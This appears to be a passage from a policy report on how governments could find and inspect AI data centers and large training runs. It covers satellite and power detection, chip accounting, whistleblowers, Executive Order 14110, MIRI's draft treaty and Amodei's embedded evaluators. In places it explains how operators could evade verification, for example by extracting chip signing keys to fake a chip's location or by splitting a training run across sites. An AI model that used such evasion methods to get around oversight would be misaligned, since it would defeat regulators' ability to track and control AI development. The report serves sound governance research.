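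Suppose that computing per megawatt keeps rising by 40 percent a year, as it has at the record-holding sites. Chips alone would then take almost 12 years to match the fifty-fold saving that centrifuges brought. Better algorithms would shorten that, since Patel and Han's 44-fold gain over six years works out to about 1.9-fold a year. Together, the two trends would give:

- yearly reduction in energy for the same capability: 1.4 × 1.9 ≈ 2.7-fold
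- time to a fifty-fold reduction: ln 50 ÷ ln 2.7 ≈ 4 years

At that rate, a model that takes 17 MW of IT power to train over 100 days today would take about 2.4 MW over the same period two years from now. The estimate is rough, since algorithms may improve at a different pace for large models.

| Evidence of a secret training run | As chips and algorithms improve, for a model of fixed capability |
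|---|---|
| Electricity and heat | Shrinks |
| Land, cooling equipment and substations | Shrinks |
| Number of chips | Shrinks |
| Dependence on a few chip factories | Stays, unless more countries learn to make advanced chips |
| People who know about the project | Stays at first, but shrinks if AI does more of the work |

The largest sites are nevertheless growing, because companies use the savings to train better models and serve more customers. Verifiers will therefore be able to monitor the most advanced developers by watching large buildings for some time. Stopping everyone from reaching a particular capability will get harder, because verifiers will have to find smaller and smaller facilities. Baker and colleagues think it probably isn't possible to prevent this indefinitely. They would use verification to learn about new capabilities early, so that governments can prepare defenses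 before the capabilities spread.

### How much Epoch AI has found

When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, it estimated that the listed sites held 15 percent of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered. On December 3, 2026, it estimated that the database covered 46 percent of the capacity deployed worldwide, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The improvement is large, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because companies may take months to install chips after delivery.

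The calculation is simple in principle:

coverage = computing capacity at the listed sites ÷ capacity of all AI chips in use

The numerator is the sum of Epoch AI's estimates for individual sites, and the denominator is based on its separate estimates of chip sales. Errors in either number change the result, which helps explain the wide interval.

The sites in the database have 15.1 GW of IT power. Assuming a round 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, they hold about 15.1 million. The rest of the world would then have:

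- at 46 percent coverage: 15.1 ÷ 0.46 − 15.1 ≈ 18 million H100-equivalents
- at 30 percent coverage: 15.1 ÷ 0.30 − 15.1 ≈ 35 million
- at 79 percent coverage: 15.1 ÷ 0.79 − 15.1 ≈ 4 million

Even 4 million H100-equivalents could do about 270 of the 100-day runs at once. But much of this capacity is probably at smaller or older sites that Epoch AI mostly leaves out, rather than at secret ones. So Epoch AI's 46 percent doesn't measure a government's chance of finding a hidden site. That chance could be higher, because governments have spies and better satellites, or lower, because most of the companies Epoch AI tracks aren't hiding their sites.

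Epoch AI usually learns about a site from news, company announcements, social media or other databases, then uses satellite images to confirm it. It sometimes finds sites by accident, as when it noticed Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio. A secret site would leave fewer leads, and an analyst without a lead has to search a much larger area.

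### Sites below 100 MW

Epoch AI says smaller data centers, below about 100 MW, could together hold a significant share of the world's AI computing. They get less press coverage and take up less space, but just one can support a training run above California's threshold.

Smaller sites also resemble a larger number of ordinary buildings. The United States had about 5.9 million commercial buildings in 2018, nearly all of them below 18,500 square meters. If 3 percent have a cooling tower, as Koopmanschap and Barten report for buildings below that size, an analyst looking for small data centers with cooling towers would have around 175,000 candidates. Software could rule out most of them, but if it wrongly flagged 1 percent, the analyst would have 1,750 false leads. It might also miss the real data centers, as Joshua Clymer's program did below 10 MW.

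National electricity totals help even less. The 24 MW of facility power that a 100-day run needs is about 0.002 percent of China's average electricity demand. No analyst could find a load that small by subtracting known uses from national generation, as the CIA's economists tried to do in the Urals. Local grid records might still show the facility as a large new customer.

### Why China is harder

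Satellites can photograph China as easily as Texas, but analysts have less information about where to look in China. Permit records vary widely between countries, and Chinese substations are often covered, so analysts have one fewer feature to recognize. Epoch AI partly compensates by including smaller sites abroad than it would in the United States.

Chinese paperwork can still reveal planned data centers. In July 2025, Bloomberg used investment approvals, tenders and company filings to identify plans for more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers in western China. Most of the chips were to go to a single compound in Xinjiang. The documents did not show whether the companies had obtained the chips, which the United States restricted.

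Chip sales into China are also harder to track. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into the country in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they could do nine of the 100-day runs at once. Chinese companies such as Huawei also design their own AI chips, and a chip made and installed in China never appears in customs records.

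### Could a large secret site last?

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) think governments could plausibly detect large AI facilities without the host country's cooperation. Governments would combine satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data, financial records and whistleblower reports, since no single method is reliable. The researchers are less confident about detecting computing spread across many smaller sites, and they think rough energy measurements might reveal only large violations.

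Baker and colleagues think a determined government could hide a facility from images and open sources, so they rely more on following chips from the factory onward and on people who know about the project. They also note that hiding a site can create new evidence. For example, an unusual building might require one of the few contractors with the right experience, whose employees could talk.

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty with a much lower threshold. It would put every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents under monitoring. Sixteen H100s need about 23 kilowatts of IT power, less than a quarter of what one GB200 rack uses, which is too little to find them by their electricity use or cooling. Enforcement at this scale would depend almost entirely on knowing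 where the chips went.

These views are compatible if they are about sites of different sizes. A government would have great difficulty hiding a gigawatt campus from other governments for the years it takes to build. A site of 10 or 20 MW is a different matter. An inconclusive search should also reassure a verifier much less about small sites. Suppose it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a secret site exists, searches, and finds nothing:

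- if the search would find 80 percent of such sites: (0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 5 percent
- if the search would find 30 percent of them: (0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15 percent

### Following the chips and the money

A verifier that can't find a small building may still notice that its chips are missing. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and sellers know how many they ship. In principle the accounting resembles nuclear safeguards:

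chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips at declared sites − chips destroyed or worn out

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium dissolved in a tank, because inspectors can count them one by one. But outsiders have only estimates of total sales. If the world has 33 million H100-equivalents and the estimate is off by 5 percent, the error is about 1.6 million, enough for more than 100 of the 100-day runs. A verifier would need the manufacturers' records and would have to trace chips through every resale. Baker and colleagues expect this to be hard for chips already sold, though they think it might be possible to find out where many of them are and who owns them.

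Customs records could help where chips cross a border. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for regions that import far more chips than their declared data centers need, much as UN inspectors in Iraq looked for unexplained imports of bacterial nutrients. They cite Blue Lantern, a US program that checks whether exported military equipment reached the buyer named in the license. Suppliers of transformers, generators and cooling equipment also keep records, though most of their customers have nothing to do with AI.

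Spending on an undeclared data center might be easier to notice than its power use. At Epoch AI's average of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, a 17 MW site would cost about $650 million, more than two-thirds of it for servers and networking. Banks already report suspicious transactions to the US Treasury, and Wasil and colleagues propose requiring them to flag large purchases of AI hardware too. The payments would reveal much less if a government made them itself.

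### Whistleblowers

Even a small data center needs people to build it, maintain it and train models in it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts exclude many others who might notice something, such as construction workers and suppliers' staff.

Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports it for three years is:

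- with 500 people: 0.999^(500 × 3) ≈ 22 percent
- with 50 people: 0.999^(50 × 3) ≈ 86 percent

The result depends heavily on the 0.1 percent figure, which the Soviet biological weapons program suggests could be far too high for a closed society. Biopreparat ran for about fifteen years before Vladimir Pasechnik defected. Many of its tens of thousands of employees may not have known its real purpose, and those who did had few safe ways to tell anyone.

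Rewards and protection could make reporting more likely. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016 Merrill Lynch agreed to pay $415 million for misusing customers' money, and three whistleblowers received $83 million. Because a government could stop employees from contacting a verifier, Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular in-person interviews. Baker and colleagues think that such programs could start sooner than the technical methods, but that the programs' reliability is unclear and could fall as AI takes over more of the work.

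Some discoveries don't require an insider, as the garden hose in Reedley showed. Whether the lead is a tip, a missing shipment or a warm roof, someone eventually has to go inside. According to MIT News, the IAEA used its rights under the Additional Protocol to make at least 60 visits to places outside Iran's declared nuclear program in about three years. No treaty gives anyone a similar right to enter a suspected data center.

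## Proposals to register, license and inspect AI data centers

American officials have no general right to enter a data center and check what its computers are doing. The table compares US rules for data centers with those for nuclear sites and high-containment laboratories.

| | Nuclear sites | High-containment laboratories | AI data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a duty | Building or running a reactor, or holding nuclear material | Holding a select agent, or taking federal research money | For the site: pollution, water use, power demand. For the developer: training compute |
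| What the law controls | The reactor, its fuel and its operators | Listed agents, the rooms that hold them, the people with access | Construction, emissions, load on the grid |
| Who licenses | NRC | The select agent program registers some laboratories; no federal agency licenses the rest | No agency licenses the computing |
| What siting rules weigh | Nearby population, earthquakes, floods, evacuation | Local zoning, plus environmental effects if federal money pays for the building | Local zoning, wetlands, air quality |
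| What inspectors may see | Nearly everything, with the same access as employees | Registered rooms, records and staff lists | The equipment that each permit covers |
| Can officials stop work before it starts? | Yes | Yes for select agents; otherwise mostly by withholding money | They can delay the building or its power supply, but not a training run |

### Why chips are easy to count and hard to inspect

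Inspectors can count chips exactly, unlike dissolved plutonium, so if a site has declared 100,000 chips and has only 99,900, someone has to explain the missing 100.

Owning chips proves little about how they are used, since the same GPU can train an advanced model one week and forecast the weather the next. Hardly anyone needs highly enriched uranium, so a government can account for every kilogram. Microbes are a closer comparison to chips, because a vaccine maker and a weapons maker may grow the same one. But only 230 organizations were registered to hold select agents (regulated pathogens and toxins) in 2024, while a list of controlled chips would affect most of the AI industry.

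A training run leaves only files, which the operator can move elsewhere and delete, whereas uranium leaves particles that an inspector can swab up later. An inspector who arrives a week after a secret run may find only idle chips. Inspectors therefore have to watch during the run or have records that the operator could not have altered.

A siting rule for AI data centers would protect the public less than one for reactors does, because a reactor accident mostly endangers people nearby, while a model can do harm over the internet from anywhere. The clearest benefit would be to gather chips in fewer places, where inspectors could watch them more easily.

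A license that limits equipment would also achieve less for a data center than it does for a research reactor. A data center limited to 17 MW of IT power could still complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 100 days with the mix of chips at Google's Omaha site, or in about four months with H100s.

### Executive Order 14110

The United States once started to collect reports on computing clusters. President Biden told the Commerce Department in Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, to require reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large cluster. The reports were to include the cluster's location and total computing power.

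Until the department wrote its own definition, the duty applied to machines in a single data center if their network ran at over 100 gigabits per second and they could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. Developers had a separate duty to report on training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

The order didn't say which number format to assume when adding up a cluster's speed. For Nvidia's H100, the choice makes a fourfold difference:

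- 8-bit numbers, at the speed Nvidia advertises with sparsity: about 25,300 chips
- 8-bit numbers without sparsity: about 50,500 chips
- 16-bit numbers without sparsity: about 101,000 chips

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that would require quarterly reports. The proposal excluded sparsity from the measure of computing performance and raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second.

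A cluster of 50,500 chips needs about 73 MW of IT power and could reach 10^26 operations in 29 days at 40 percent utilization. A smaller cluster could do the same run more slowly. A company with 40,000 chips at each of two sites would not have had to report either cluster, though it would still have had to report the run.

The government would have learned the location and size of the largest clusters from these reports, as long as owners were honest. The order did not require inspections, but officials could have compared each report with satellite images and power records, which are much better for checking a declared figure than for estimating one without a declaration.

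President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the Commerce Department finalized its rule. No comparable federal requirement to report clusters appears to have replaced it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York law require developers to publish safety frameworks and summaries of their tests, though New York's law doesn't take effect until January. Those requirements concern developers' models and could be met without listing data centers. AI chief executives have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which encourages companies to let in outside evaluators.

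### Baker and colleagues' six layers

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts to develop the most detailed design for inspections. They wrote it for international agreements, but a national regulator could use much of it. It covers only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months.

They propose six kinds of evidence, which they call layers. Each one, fully developed, should be able to verify compliance without the others.

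| Layer | What an inspector would do | What it could help establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Check that the chips are genuine, then collect their signed records | Kind of work, computation per model | Insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Attach devices to the cables between chips | Kind of work, computation per model | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
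| Power meters and other sensors | Seal meters in place and re-run samples of declared work | Kind of work, computation per model | Needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programs | Give staff a safe way to report | Any of the five questions | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Question staff and compare their accounts | Any of the five questions | Some people lie well |
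| National intelligence | Usually nothing on site | Any of the five questions, including whether a hidden site exists | Hard to prove to other countries |

The first layer would give the most detail. Some chips can already encrypt their memory and produce a signed statement identifying the program they have loaded. An inspector could collect those statements and compare them with what the operator declared. But the inspector would have to trust whoever designed and made the chip, and a rival government might suspect a hidden flaw. Checking a finished chip's circuits against its published design is an open research problem.

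Taps would be easier to add to existing sites. A sealed device on the cable could record the data that chips exchange during training, and a trusted computer could check whether the declared program would have produced that data.

Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the first three layers until much more research is done. The other three could start sooner. If each had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, independently of the others, all three would miss it 12.5 percent of the time. They may be less independent in practice, because a project staffed by a small, loyal group could defeat both the whistleblower program and the interviews.

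### Counting chips, checking their hours and limiting their cables

Inspectors could begin with simpler tools. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, MIRI) finds that physical inspections could start immediately if governments agreed to them. Inspectors would visit each declared data center, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. This would confirm a site's size much more accurately than a satellite image.

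Chips could later report their own locations. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the exchange. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 km away. An operator can't make a more distant chip reply that quickly, but an operator that extracted the chip's secret signing key could put the key in another device near the server and move the chip anywhere.

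To learn what the chips did, the inspector would ask for a register of their work, check samples of it, and add up the hours that remain. Suppose a site has 50,000 H100s and the operator can account for 34 million chip-hours in a 30-day month:

- available: 50,000 × 24 × 30 = 36 million chip-hours
- unexplained: 36 − 34 = 2 million chip-hours
- possible hidden work at 40 percent utilization: 2 million × 3,600 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 5.7 × 10^24 operations

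That would leave too little for a run above California's threshold, even if the operator saved up the same gap for a year.

Another method would make large training runs impractical rather than try to detect them. Inspectors would let chips exchange data freely within groups of, say, 128, but limit how much data the cables between groups can carry. Answers to customers are short enough to get through, but the updates that chips exchange during training are so large that sending them between groups would take too long.

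If 128 chips produce 100,000 tokens a second and each token takes 4 bytes, they send out 0.4 megabytes a second. An inspector might allow ten times that. At that limit, sending the one terabyte of changes from the earlier example of a 500-billion-parameter model would take almost three days. Even training with DiLoCo, which exchanges changes only once in hundreds of steps, would be very slow.

A group of 128 H100s working alone would need 31 years to reach 10^26 operations. An inspector would have to confirm that nobody had added a cable connecting the group to other chips, but wouldn't need to see any code. The main drawback is that limiting these connections would also block legitimate training, so the limit suits sites meant only to serve customers.

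### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's later proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), goes much further. It describes a halt led by the United States and China that could last for decades. Training runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal, and those between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring.

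The upper limit is a hundredth of California's threshold. Google's Omaha site could reach it in less than two hours. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times as much computation as the limit.

The draft also bans any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running unmonitored at 40 percent utilization, they could reach 10^22 operations, the threshold for needing approval, in about nine days. Reaching 10^24, the threshold for prohibition, would take them about two and a half years.

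Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and would try to determine whether each group of chips was being used to train a model or run a finished one. Member countries could also demand "challenge inspections" of suspected sites. Of the designs described here, this one comes closest to covering all five questions, because it involves first locating the world's AI chips and then controlling where they may be.

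Chip limits alone would not be enough, since better algorithms would let developers do more with each permitted run. The draft treaty therefore also restricts some AI research and relies on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce those restrictions. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would give up some benefits of AI, risk leaks, impose costs on industry and create some opportunities for authoritarian control. They think racing toward superintelligence is more dangerous, but acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will to sign it.

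### Amodei's plan for evaluators inside companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) proposes a law that would send inspectors to AI developers instead of data centers. The law would have five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and limits on the pace of the most advanced models.

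The evaluators would have much the same access as employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by GovAI, an AI policy research center, suggests that they first examine how a company monitors the AI agents working inside it, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the company's models behave as intended. The work would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

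An evaluator with this access could look up which chips worked on a model and for how long. This would show what kind of work a site is doing and how much computation went into a model, which are the two hardest things to determine from outside. The evaluator could learn this even if the company had split the run among four rented data centers, which could keep an inspector at any one of them from finding out. But the evaluator would learn nothing about companies the law didn't cover or projects a company left out of its records.

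Amodei also wants government agencies, or testers they license, to examine models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. He calls for blocking training or deployment when a model passes a capability threshold "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The technology commentator Parekh describes this arrangement as close to a license to train (2026, *AI*).

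This would apply earlier than Amodei's previous proposal. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he had compared AI testing to inspecting aircraft before they ship. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports starting sooner, arguing that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in the matter, since it is becoming an embedded evaluator.

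Stopping a training run before it starts is still difficult, because an agency can't test a model that hasn't been trained. It would have to judge the run from the company's plans and smaller models, or test the new model during training and stop the run if the model exceeded a threshold.

The speed limit would make a company wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests that the law set this wait at 60 to 90 days. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will start with 14 days. The company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

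In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He imagines that self-improving AI needs six more generations to become extremely capable. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

Companies have begun to try embedded evaluators. Anthropic is working with some, and on November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

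### Trade secrets and security

A dishonest inspector could do serious damage by copying a model, since a one-terabyte drive can hold 500 billion parameters at 2 bytes each. Companies also want to protect their training methods and their customers' data. Governments worry that a list of important sites would help anyone planning to attack them, a concern Iran has raised about the IAEA.

Counting chips, sealing meters and limiting cables avoid most of this risk because they require no access to a model. When inspectors need to check code or data, Baker and colleagues propose using sealed computers that report only whether the declaration is accurate. Embedded evaluators can work on the company's own machines, so the files don't have to leave the company. GovAI considers this safer than other ways of giving outsiders deep access.

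These precautions involve a trade-off, because inspectors who see less are easier to fool. This is less of a problem for domestic regulators than for treaty inspectors, since regulators can vet their own staff and prosecute leaks. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could concentrate information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any action against an operator.

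### Cost and delay

Inspectors themselves would cost little compared with the data centers. If the government stationed two at each of the 96 sites in Epoch AI's database, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear plants, it would need 192 people, who would cost $48 million a year at an assumed $250,000 each. At Epoch AI's average price, those sites cost more than $570 billion to build.

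Waiting for permission could cost far more. A site with 1 GW of IT power contains roughly $25 billion worth of servers and networking equipment. If this equipment loses its value evenly over five years, a 60-day delay in opening wastes about $820 million. A licensing system as slow as the nuclear one would leave chips out of date before they could run. A regulator could reduce the cost by reviewing plans during construction.

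During Amodei's waiting period, chips could still serve customers or do safety research, but the developer would lose ground to competitors. He calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial," since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A rule that applied to all of them would reduce that disadvantage, except against foreign developers.

### Ordinary cloud customers

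A rule that applies to whole data centers could affect everyone who rents AI chips in them, including the many customers whose work a government would not want to inspect. Cloud companies bill by the hour, so they already keep usage records that would be enough to exempt most of these customers.

Even at full speed with 8-bit numbers, an H100 needs 14 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations, so a customer who has used less than that can't have completed such a run there. A start-up that rents eight H100s for a week uses 1,344 chip-hours. The inspector could ask only about the few very large accounts.

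A developer might spread its work among many accounts or several cloud companies, so regulators would need to know who controlled each account. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report certain large training runs. The department had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.

The objection is much stronger against MIRI's treaty, under which the same start-up would pass 10^22 operations in its third week and need an international authority's approval.

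### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The phrase usually means that an industry has gained control over its regulator, but critics of AI laws often use it to argue that large companies want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. That fear is reasonable given the high cost of nuclear licensing.

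Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wants product liability lawsuits to discipline AI companies instead of a system of government approvals. He also thinks the fears behind such plans are exaggerated, telling an interviewer, "I think this is becoming a panic," according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

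Amodei's plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most small developers would be exempt. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes him as saying that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think liability is necessary but not enough. A lawsuit normally comes after someone has been harmed, and a company may be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

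These replies weaken the charge but don't refute it. A newcomer would face the full rules just as it caught up with the leaders, and those leaders would probably have helped write the tests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts the companies' influence for a different reason. He wants regulation but objects to letting the industry police itself, and he points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. His objection supports a well-funded agency with its own experts, which is closer to what Amodei now proposes than to what Sacks wants.

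### Capability limits instead of facility rules

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also from November 30, raises the more basic question of whether the size of a data center is the right thing to regulate. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to a summary by Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, companies would agree on a series of thresholds and pass each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. Downes dismisses this as a fancy way of having no limits.

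The case for measuring capability is strong. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, so a law based on compute could miss some of the most advanced models. Parekh reports that Amodei also prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing, because they reward companies for making models safer.

Finding a good measure is harder. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested perplexity, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. It is a standard measure of how well a model predicts text:

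perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones, so a lower perplexity is better. But the three Claude Sonnet models with nearly the same pretraining loss would have counted as about equal under a limit on perplexity before reinforcement learning, even though their capabilities differed.

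A capability rule also depends on having the model to test. OpenAI's essay gives the government no role in enforcement, according to Parekh, so a company could decline to submit its model. Even an agency with the power to demand a model would have to know it existed. The agency could use a register of large clusters to identify which operators to ask, though the register would miss a developer using 17 MW at an undeclared site.
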